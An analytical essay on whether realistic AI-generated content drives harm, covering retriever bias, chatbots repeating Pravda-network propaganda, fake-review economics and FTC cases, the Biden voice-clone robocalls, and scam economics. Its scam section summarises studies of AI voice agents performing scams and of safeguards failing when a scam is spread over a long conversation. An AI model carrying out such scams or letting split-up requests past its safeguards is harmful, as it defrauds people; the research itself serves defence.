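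Annotators who didn't know which version was which compared 50 pairs from each collection. By majority vote, they found the two versions equally relevant in 100% of pairs from one collection and 98% from the other, and equally well written in 86% and 90%, respectively. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, so the check wasn't independent.

All four neural retrievers favoured the machine versions in both collections. The main score is roughly the percentage of queries for which a relevant passage from a given source came first. On the abstracts, the retriever ANCE scored 24.7 for machine text and 15.3 for human text. The smallest gap was for TAS-B on Wikipedia, at 27.6 for machine text and 25.7 for human text. The gaps narrowed when the researchers counted the top five results instead of only the first. BM25 favoured human text, 26.7 to 21.0, but when the neural program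 monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, machine text led 39.7 to 19.7.

So the software distinguished between texts that people had judged equivalent. The annotators weren't guessing who wrote each passage, but their ratings still did not predict which one would rank higher.

Huang and colleagues found that lexical retrievers such as BM25 rank human-written documents higher when people write the queries, and machine-written documents higher when a language model rephrases those queries. This could matter more as chatbots run searches for their users.

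Later work has narrowed the finding about neural retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but noticed that all the neural models in it had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. The retriever Contriever favoured human abstracts by 27.7 to 22.7 without that training, and machine versions by 31.0 to 24.0 with it. Other models without MS MARCO training favoured one kind of text on the abstracts and the other kind on Wikipedia.

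A broader test by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, covered 13 retrievers and 14 collections. It compared the shares of the top five results that went to human and machine text, giving higher positions more weight. Each of the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels gave machine text the larger share on all 14 collections. That share ranged from just over 50% to about 67%, and was typically nearer 55%. Retrievers with other training gave mixed results, and some strongly preferred human text.

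The cause is less certain. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the wording. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity, as machine text does, so a retriever could learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between perplexity and a document's score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which would explain about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for the perplexity explanation.

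None of these experiments tested Google, which combines text matching with many other signals. The experiments used careful rewrites of good originals, not spam. The bias exists in a common type of retriever, but its effect on a content farm's income is unknown.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

Some publishers seem not to need visitors. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites aimed at 49 countries, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the monitoring company NewsGuard that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Decoder notes that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, inferred that the articles were meant for chatbots and called the practice "LLM grooming". The inference is plausible but rests largely on the lack of readers, and an operation could also publish millions of unread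 articles to impress its funders.

The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains, and writes almost nothing itself. AI tools have helped it republish in bulk, but people may well have written the underlying claims, so the tools mostly add volume.

Pravda articles could reach a chatbot's answers through training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for them in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had memorised them, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023.

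DFRLab's tests on older propaganda show that technical details affect what a model absorbs. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed the rest almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text because they load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. DFRLab says the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models, but its failure to find any effect from the nearly 10,000 archived pages is a reason for doubt.

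Chatbots can also find the articles by searching the web while they answer a question. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and many other outlets reported the result.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, criticises that audit for withholding its full prompts, choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false. In April 2025, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each from two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning.

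Those citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers therefore attribute them to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than to successful grooming. But a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and the researchers concede that some voids may be artificial. Thirteen prompts are also too few to establish how often such citations occur.

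The choice of questions strongly affects the result. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about data voids, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the cases where it repeated one, which is roughly 34% of everything it answered. The equivalent figures for Claude were 28% and 20%. When Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

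In an audit of ordinary election questions, by contrast, AI assistants rarely cited the network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of them went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations of hostile-state sources were most common on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids can't explain. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told voters that a source was state-affiliated.

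Other covert sites may be better than Pravda at getting chatbots to repeat their claims. The think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions, including one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it, while 52% rejected the claims in some way. Some of the models were old or available only through developer tools, so the rate for ordinary users could be lower.

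In all these cases, a person may end up believing something false, but they judge the chatbot's answer and may never open the page behind it. How convincing the page is therefore matters less than whether the chatbot retrieves it and how it describes the source. An obvious defence is to block known sites, and GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191. Without the block, those sites appeared in the searches behind 30 of 34 answers; with it, they appeared in only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed between the two runs, at 10 and 13, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list.

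## Fake reviews: star averages and the people who read the text

Shoppers read reviews, so harm from fake ones is more likely to depend on realism than harm from spam pages or unheard songs. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) cites research in which reviews strongly influenced the decisions of about 70% of consumers. A review that gets past the platform's filter counts toward the product's star rating and supplies text that a shopper may or may not read. A fake review's success can therefore depend on the filter, the rating or the reader, and good writing helps a fraudster with some of these much more than with others.

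### How many five-star reviews it takes

Suppose a product has *n* reviews that average *m* stars. To raise the average to a target *t*, the seller needs at least

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (5 − *t*)

new five-star reviews. With 20 reviews averaging 3.8 and a target of 4.3, that is 20 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 14.3, so the seller needs 15. For a product that starts at 3.8:

| Target average | With 20 reviews | With 200 reviews |
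|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4 | 40 |
| 4.3 | 15 | 143 |
| 4.5 | 28 | 280 |
| 4.8 | 100 | 1,000 |

The wording of the reviews doesn't affect any of these numbers. Fifteen reviews that say only "good" raise the average as much as fifteen vivid paragraphs. Manipulating a new product's average takes few fake reviews, and gaining the last few tenths of a star takes the most.

The rating also affects who sees the product, because Amazon and similar platforms use ratings in their search rankings (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*). A shopper may never scroll far enough to find an honest competitor with 3.8 stars.

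Some platforms weight ratings instead of averaging them equally. Amazon calculates its stars with a model that includes factors such as a rating's age and whether the reviewer bought the product on Amazon. If a platform gave unverified reviews half the usual weight, the seller with 20 reviews would need 29 of them instead of 15. But if it gave older reviews half weight, 8 new ones would be enough until they aged too. Platforms can still have good reasons to favour recent ratings. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) modelled a mobile game store and found that giving recent ratings more weight could make developers improve their games substantially more often.

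### What bought reviews did before chatbots

Sellers were buying reviews well before chatbots could write them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) uses hand-collected data from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers for their products, and tracks those products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon. Average ratings and review counts rose significantly after a seller started buying reviews, but only for a short time.

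A seller might also advertise more or cut the price at that point, so a rise in sales wouldn't prove that the reviews caused it. The researchers therefore used a brief period when Amazon suddenly deleted large numbers of reviews, and compared the sales ranks of affected products with those of similar ones. They concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. These results mostly contradict some economists' argument that bought reviews might be harmless, as a kind of advertising that gets a good new product noticed. He's dissertation, which includes the study, interprets the results as a sign that most sellers who bought reviews were selling low-quality goods.

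When Amazon deleted a review, its stars and text disappeared together, so we can't tell from the purge whether the stars or the text had been driving sales. The purge does show that fake reviews from before generative text was widespread were already good enough to have a large effect. A generator could therefore be useful to a seller by producing reviews more cheaply, even if they were no better.

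### What a review costs, and what the filter checks

Writing the text is a small part of the cost of a fake review. Osborne wrote in 2026 that sellers still recruit reviewers on Facebook and pay them with free products or commissions, while specialised websites coordinate people or bots to do the same work. A seller who refunds a real customer gets a review from an established account with a genuine purchase. If each of these reviews costs $25, the 15 needed to raise a product's average from 3.8 to 4.3 stars cost $375. A chatbot that saves each reviewer five minutes of typing might reduce that total by $15 or $20.

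Getting the text for free saves a larger share of the cost where people can post reviews without buying anything, as on a map listing for a local plumber, because the seller there pays mainly for accounts and text.

Better text may also help reviews get past the filter. If the filter removes 40% of a seller's bought reviews, the seller has to order 25 to keep 15, at a cost of $625. If more natural writing raised the pass rate from 60% to 75%, the seller would need only 20 and would save $125. This is a benefit of realism, or at least of whatever the filter misclassifies as realism, and its size depends on how much the filter relies on text.

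Platforms don't say how much that is, but they have plenty of other evidence. In 2022, He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two colleagues published a method that uses network structure to find sellers who buy fake reviews. The same paid reviewers work for many sellers, so the products they review form clusters. Better-written reviews wouldn't hide a cluster, although a seller could avoid one by recruiting people who have never written paid reviews.

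### Whether people and programs can spot generated reviews

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 human-written reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had ChatGPT o1 write another 25. The prompts asked for slang, uneven lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Then 288 adults in the UK read all 50 and labelled each one real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time. They leaned towards "real" and could hardly tell the two kinds apart, labelling 65.8% of the human reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones as real.

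Seven language models did the same task and scored between 36% and 50%. Grok-3 reached 50% by labelling every review real. ChatGPT o1 labelled nearly all of them real, so it missed almost all the fakes it had written itself. Overall, the seven models detected 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people.

These were general-purpose chatbots from early 2025 with no special training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people struggled to identify generated reviews but a model trained to detect them did well. They also cite later work in which detectors failed on text from a generator that wasn't in their training data. The chatbots' poor scores are therefore weak evidence about a platform's own filter, which can have both special training and account data.

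The experiment also measured judgments of who wrote each review, not of whether the review was honest, which is what matters to a shopper. A 2023 study for the UK government estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake. At that rate, two or three of the 25 "real" reviews would be dishonest.

The most useful result for assessing misuse is that people tended to call highly rated reviews fake, whoever had written them. Higher ratings went with lower accuracy on human reviews (a correlation of −0.72) and higher accuracy on generated ones (0.75). The generated reviews averaged 3.9 stars, but a seller who wants to raise an average will order only five-star reviews, the kind readers trust least. The 64% acceptance rate therefore probably overstates how often readers would accept the fakes that sellers actually buy.

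Attacking a competitor is easier. Once the product in the earlier example has 35 reviews averaging 4.3, seven one-star reviews will bring the average back below 3.8, and readers are less inclined to doubt them.

### Careful readers and automatic summaries

Wording mainly affects shoppers who distrust the stars and read the text. Someone hiring a roofer may find only six reviews and read every one, because a bad choice would cost thousands. A generated review that describes how the firm handled the insurance paperwork could persuade them to hire it, when another five-star rating with no text would not. Realism is necessary here, because a reader who spots the fake will ignore it or avoid the firm, but it isn't sufficient, because a bland review can pass as human and change nobody's mind. Meng and colleagues didn't measure purchases, and I know of no field experiment that held the stars constant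 and varied only how human the text sounded.

Many shoppers now read a summary before any individual review. Amazon introduced AI-written review summaries in 2023. Ratings without text don't contribute to such a summary, so a seller who wants to influence it has to supply words. If 15 of a lamp's 35 reviews praise its battery, the summary will probably mention the battery, even if the reviews are stiffly written. Repeating a claim should therefore matter more than sounding human. A summariser is also unlikely to leave out fakes unless it is designed to, if it resembles the chatbots that accepted nine in ten of them. A platform can limit the damage by summarising only reviews from verified purchases, which would mean the seller needs real orders again.

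### The US rule on fake reviews

The main US law on fake reviews is a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024 and prohibits businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also bars them from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

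The rule covers ratings "regardless of whether they include any text or narrative", according to the copy attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). A five-star rating with no text can therefore break the law if the person who left it never used the product. Whether a review is fake under the rule doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds or on whether a person or a program wrote it.

Enforcement started slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That case was mainly about false earnings claims, but it also covered testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. On 22 December the agency sent warning letters to ten businesses it didn't name.

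Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC charged TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. Its website had carried several thousand five-star reviews by employees posing as customers. The company controlled the site, so the reviews didn't have to get past an independent filter. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, part of which the FTC agreed to suspend once the company and its owners had paid $750,000. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair firms that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews for them, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports. The defendants, their employees and close relatives had posted the ratings, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

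According to the allegations in these three cases, people wrote the reviews. A generator could have saved TruHeight's employees a lot of typing, but the scheme didn't need one.

Other FTC cases show how far an average can move without any forged text. The FTC accused the review platform Sitejabber of inflating averages with ratings from people who hadn't necessarily experienced the product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* reports that one business on the platform would have shown 2.19 stars from 1,443 reviews without the ratings collected through surveys. Raising that to 4.3 would take 4,350 five-star ratings, far more than most sellers could buy one at a time. A business can also hide bad reviews. Newsroom America reported that this was one of the allegations behind the clothing retailer SHEIN's $100 million settlement in November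 2026. If the product with 20 reviews and a 3.8 average had four one-star reviews, hiding them would raise its average to 4.5, the same increase as buying 28 fake five-star reviews.

### Rytr: volume or plausibility

The FTC's best-known case about generated reviews was against Rytr, an AI writing service, rather than a seller. One of the service's 43 functions wrote testimonials and reviews, and subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for moving and packing services. Another generated more than 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, an average of about one every 68 seconds. At the subscription price, each of those reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent.

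In its complaint, the FTC objected to both the volume and the plausibility of the reviews. It used volume as evidence of what the tool was probably for, since hardly anyone has an honest use for 10,000 reviews, and to support its prediction of a "glut" of fakes. Plausibility helped it meet the US legal test for an unfair practice, which requires that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury. The FTC argued that they couldn't because the reviews looked authentic.

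That argument relied on realism more than it had to. A shopper who recognised every fake would still see the inflated average and search results ranked partly by it. The FTC's own example reviews weren't especially convincing. Rytr generated one that praised a canvas messenger bag for its "hard shell exterior", and another of a roofing company in the voice of a customer who was himself a roofer. A careful reader might well have dismissed both, but either could have been posted with a five-star rating.

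Another objection in the complaint was that Rytr invented details the user hadn't supplied. Given little more than "dog shampoo", it wrote that a pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Anyone who posted that would almost certainly be making a false claim, even if they posted only one review and every reader doubted it.

Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning it from offering a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. On 22 December 2025, the commission cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. The White House had directed the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint had never alleged that anyone published the reviews, or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. It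 also found that the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.

The missing allegation matters for measuring misuse as well as for the law. The FTC counted reviews when they were generated, before any had been filtered, changed an average or reached a reader. Posting 83,000 reviews would take a very large number of accounts, and the complaint doesn't show that the subscriber had them. Still, it is hard to think of another use for 83,000 reviews of moving companies. The first-draft defence fits a customer who wants help with one review much better than it fits the 24 heaviest users.

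## Robocalls: call volume, caller identity and the cost of conversation

A robocall is a phone call that a computer dials to play a recorded or synthetic voice. Phone companies' systems determine whether it gets through, and an unwanted call is a nuisance no matter who seems to be speaking. But a scam call makes money only if the recipient responds, so the recipient's judgment still matters at that step.

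The best-documented voice-cloned robocalls went to voters in New Hampshire on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to "save" their vote for the November election, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

### A $150 recording and 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, reconstructed what he did from emails, texts and an interview. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

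Kramer then gave the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that sells automated calls. He had asked for roughly 25,000 calls. The company placed 9,581 on Sunday evening, the last at 7:12, about an hour after the scheduled start.

The voice therefore cost about 1.6 cents per call, excluding the dialling charge. A human impressionist might have wanted $1,000 and a few days' notice, but that would have been about 10 cents per call, and the same equipment would have played the recording just as fast. AI made the scheme quicker and cheaper to set up, but ordinary dialling technology produced the volume of calls. That volume was also small by industry standards. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, a rate at which 9,581 calls would take about six seconds.

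Kramer wanted the caller number to have a New Hampshire area code because people there would be more likely to pick up. He used the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, which he found in public campaign finance filings. The former chair was also treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden, who wasn't on the ballot. The recording ended by telling listeners to call the former chair's number if they wanted no more calls.

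Kramer also thought the voice mattered. He put "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, into the script to get people's attention, and told investigators that a known politician's AI-generated voice produces a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls. The FCC argued that a message in Kramer's own voice, from his own number, would have been pointless. That is probably right, so it is evidence that realism had some value here. But the value came from sounding like Biden, and a test of whether listeners think a voice is human wouldn't measure that.

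### Whether the calls misled anyone

The FCC's order describes one person who may have believed the message. The former party chair got 11 calls from unfamiliar numbers by about 8 p.m. on the Sunday and returned one of them. The woman who answered said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list. She may have believed the voice was his, or may just have been describing what she heard. The order doesn't say whether she voted.

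Three other recipients and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer. All three recipients realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). At Kramer's criminal trial, the early prosecution witnesses testified that the call hadn't deterred them from voting and that they never thought voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat.

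Recipients who complained, sued or testified are a poor sample because they had noticed that something was wrong. A voter who believed the message and stayed at home might never have found out that it was fake. The sample is also tiny. Even if the call had kept one recipient in ten from voting, there would be about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that six recipients chosen at random had all voted.

Any false belief also had little time to take effect. News organisations were reporting on the calls by Monday morning, and the same day the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) warned that the message appeared to be artificial. Even if every call had kept a different Biden supporter at home, Biden would have won easily. He received more than 79,000 write-in votes, and his nearest rival, Dean Phillips, received about 24,000, according to *Dean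 Phillips didn’t win the NH primary. He said so himself* (Abels, 2024).

So there is good evidence of an attempt to mislead voters, but hardly any that it worked. Some of the harm didn't depend on voters believing the message. The former party chair left dinner that evening and spent the next day trying to correct it. The League spent money and staff time telling voters that they could safely vote in both elections.

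### How phone companies vouch for a number

The number on a phone's screen is information that the caller's equipment supplies, and displaying a false one is called spoofing. US phone companies try to catch it with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC has required on internet-based phone networks since June 2021, with some exceptions. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains how it works:

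1. The caller's phone company receives a call and the number that the caller wants to display.
2. It rates how well it can vouch for that number. An A means that it knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C means that it has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.
3. It attaches the rating to the call and signs it with a digital certificate, so that other companies can detect tampering.
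4. The rating travels with the call through any companies in between.
5. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It can then use the rating, along with other information, to block the call or mark it as suspicious.

None of these steps involves listening to the message, so a fraudster with a cloned voice could get an A rating by renting a number legitimately. A genuine recording by the president would get a low rating if his staff used an unverified number.

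The carrier Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls onto the public phone network and gave every one an A rating. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the rating by mistake. It later said it had relied on a one-page form from 2021, in which its customer, Life Corporation, promised to have a verified link to any number it used. Life, a sister company of Voice Broadcasting, had no link to the former party chair's number.

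In May 2024, Lingo told the FCC that it had actually given an A to 13,235 of Life's calls showing that number. This is more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total, and the FCC hadn't yet been able to check Lingo's figure.

In a court filing, Lingo Telecom (2024) argued that it didn't know, and couldn't have known, what the calls said. That may well be true, but the FCC's complaint was about the number, which Lingo could have checked without hearing the calls. The FCC says the false ratings made other companies less likely to block or flag the calls. This is plausible, but we would need the pass rate for similar calls rated B or C to know how much difference the ratings made.

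Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed. Under the settlement, it may give an A only to calls that display a number it supplied, and it must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records (Mintz, 2024). A rule like this would have stopped Lingo from giving Kramer's calls an A, however good the imitation of Biden was.

### Penalties that don't depend on a convincing voice

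The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller number. It set a penalty of $1,000 per call, doubled it because the misconduct was deliberate and serious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls its staff verified. A violation requires intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of that intent, but didn't have to show that anyone had believed it.

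A separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, callers need the recipient's consent in advance. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) treats these voices as artificial because no person is speaking.

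Under that definition, a call needs the same consent whether its voice is robotic or a perfect clone, and whether its message is honest or fraudulent. The FCC mentioned that clones can persuade people that a relative is calling, so realism was part of its motive for acting. But the ruling also quotes Congress's finding that people consider automated calls a nuisance regardless of their content.

Kramer's calls were illegal even without the ruling, since they played a recording and the 1991 law already covered recorded calls. The ruling matters more for software that generates its replies during the call. The FCC said that the law has no exemption for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent.

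The FCC's ruling has carried less weight in court since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial judges don't have to accept the agency's interpretation of this law in civil lawsuits. A judge could therefore decide that some AI voices aren't "artificial", though the law's wording makes that difficult. In 2023, a federal appeals court described an artificial voice much as the FCC later did.

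A disclosure rule would depend even less on how the voice sounds. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose it at the start of each call. Existing rules require recorded and artificial messages to begin by identifying who is responsible for the call, but Kramer's did not. Someone willing to break that rule would presumably ignore the new one too.

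Kramer also faced criminal charges in New Hampshire, where he testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024), the suppression law covers knowing attempts to deter someone from voting, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that the calls had deterred anyone.

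Kramer's acquittal isn't evidence that the voice clone was poor, because his defence had little to do with how convincing it was. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it, and argued that the suppression law therefore didn't apply. The defence also pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate.

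The voters' civil case had a lower standard of proof, and Kramer never appeared to contest it. A federal judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500, The Laconia Daily Sun reports. Each award started as $500 under the 1991 law plus $2,000 under state election law, and the court tripled the total because he had acted knowingly. All three voters received damages even though the call hadn't fooled them. The judge also banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. In December 2025 he was still refusing to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

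### Why an implausible pitch can pay

Kramer did not need the people he called to reply, but most phone scammers have to talk a victim into sending money, and those conversations take time.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asks why scam emails about a hidden fortune still mention Nigeria, when the scam is so well known that the word gives it away. He argues that mentioning Nigeria helps the scammer because almost everyone who has heard of the scam deletes the email, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract many people who ask questions for a week, become suspicious and send nothing.

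Suppose a scammer contacts *N* people, and a share *d* of them would eventually pay. The pitch gets a reply from a share *t* of those people and a share *f* of everyone else. Each payer is worth *G* after the cost of talking to them, and each conversation with anyone else wastes *C*. Before the cost of sending the messages, the scammer makes

*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*].

When *d* is very small, the second term covers nearly everybody, so even a slight rise in *f* can cost more than a large rise in *t* brings in. An absurd pitch loses some potential victims (a lower *t*) but puts off far more time-wasters (a much lower *f*).

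In a hypothetical example, a million calls cost $10,000 and each victim loses $500. A crude pitch leads to 500 conversations, and a plausible pitch leads to 2,000.

| | Crude pitch | Plausible pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 2,000 |
| Victims | 50 | 80 |
| Money taken | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | $5,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit at $1 a conversation | $14,500 | $28,000 |

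At $20 a conversation, the plausible pitch produces more victims than the crude one but loses money. Its 1,920 fruitless conversations cost $38,400, which equals what the 80 victims bring in after the cost of talking to them, so the scammer loses the cost of placing the calls. At $1 a conversation, the plausible pitch earns almost twice as much as the crude one.

Compared with the crude pitch, the plausible one adds 1,500 conversations and 30 victims, who lose $15,000 in total, so each extra conversation brings in $10 on average. The plausible pitch is therefore more profitable only if a conversation costs the scammer less than $10.

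Herley's argument is a model that he didn't test on scammers' accounts. The same emails could come from people who write badly or copy whatever worked before. Conversations may also have been cheap for some scammers long before chatbots, because part of the industry uses forced labour. Still, the model shows why a more convincing message isn't always more profitable, and what would have to change to make it so.

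Plausibility in this sense is different from perceptual realism, since an obviously synthetic voice can give a believable reminder about an unpaid bill. Even if a lifelike voice keeps more people on the line, the scammer gains only if talking to them is cheap enough.

### When software holds the conversation

AI systems can now hold the conversation in a scam call. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* describes voice agents that Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built to carry out several common scams. The agents completed 36% of attempts, at an average cost of about 75 cents per success, which is close to the lower price in the example. However, the researchers played the victims themselves and acted gullible, so they tested whether software could complete the steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade a doubtful stranger.

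*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) also used simulated targets. It found that safeguards against a single harmful request often failed when the scam was spread over a long conversation.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion more directly in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of scams in which someone builds a romantic relationship by text message before proposing a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders and concluded that 87% of the labour consists of routine conversation that software could take over. In a week-long blind comparison, participants trusted an AI agent more than human operators. When their chat partner eventually made a request, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the humans. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the romance scam conversations the researchers gave them.

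This was a small experiment with willing participants who weren't risking their savings, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people would send money to a stranger. The comparison between AI and human operators is more useful because both worked under the same conditions. The messages were typed, so how a voice sounds didn't affect the results.

Automated conversation could be worth using even if it were less persuasive than a person. In the example, a scammer whose conversations cost $20 each can make a profit of at most $5,000, using the crude pitch. Software that costs $1 a conversation and uses the plausible pitch makes more than that once it gets 35 victims, fewer than half of the 80 that human callers would get. The scammer would earn more from each million calls while harming fewer people, and could use the extra profit to pay for more calls. An evaluator who counted only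 victims per million calls would miss this.

Realism matters in these conversations, since many victims would presumably hang up or stop replying if they realised they were dealing with a program. But the agent has to seem human for a whole call, or for weeks of messages, while answering unscripted questions. People's ratings of a short voice clip don't measure that. They also don't include the price of a conversation, which in the example determines whether the more convincing pitch is worth using.

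## Identity checks made by software

The phone companies that carried Steve Kramer's calls vouched for the calling number without examining the voice. Banks and lenders that accept customers online do examine a face or a voice to check whether an applicant is the person on an identity card, and a program usually makes that decision. A lifelike fake should therefore help a fraudster more here than it would with a play count or a ranking system, and sometimes it does. But the fakes that fool a program can differ from those that fool people, and some fraudsters have succeeded by showing the program a real face.

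### How a remote check works

Remote identity verification usually combines three tests. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie, which a face-matching program compares with the photo on the document. A liveness test checks whether the selfie shows a living person who is present at the time. Passive liveness software only analyses the images, while active software also prompts the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes a design in which an applicant has to pass both the face match and the liveness test.

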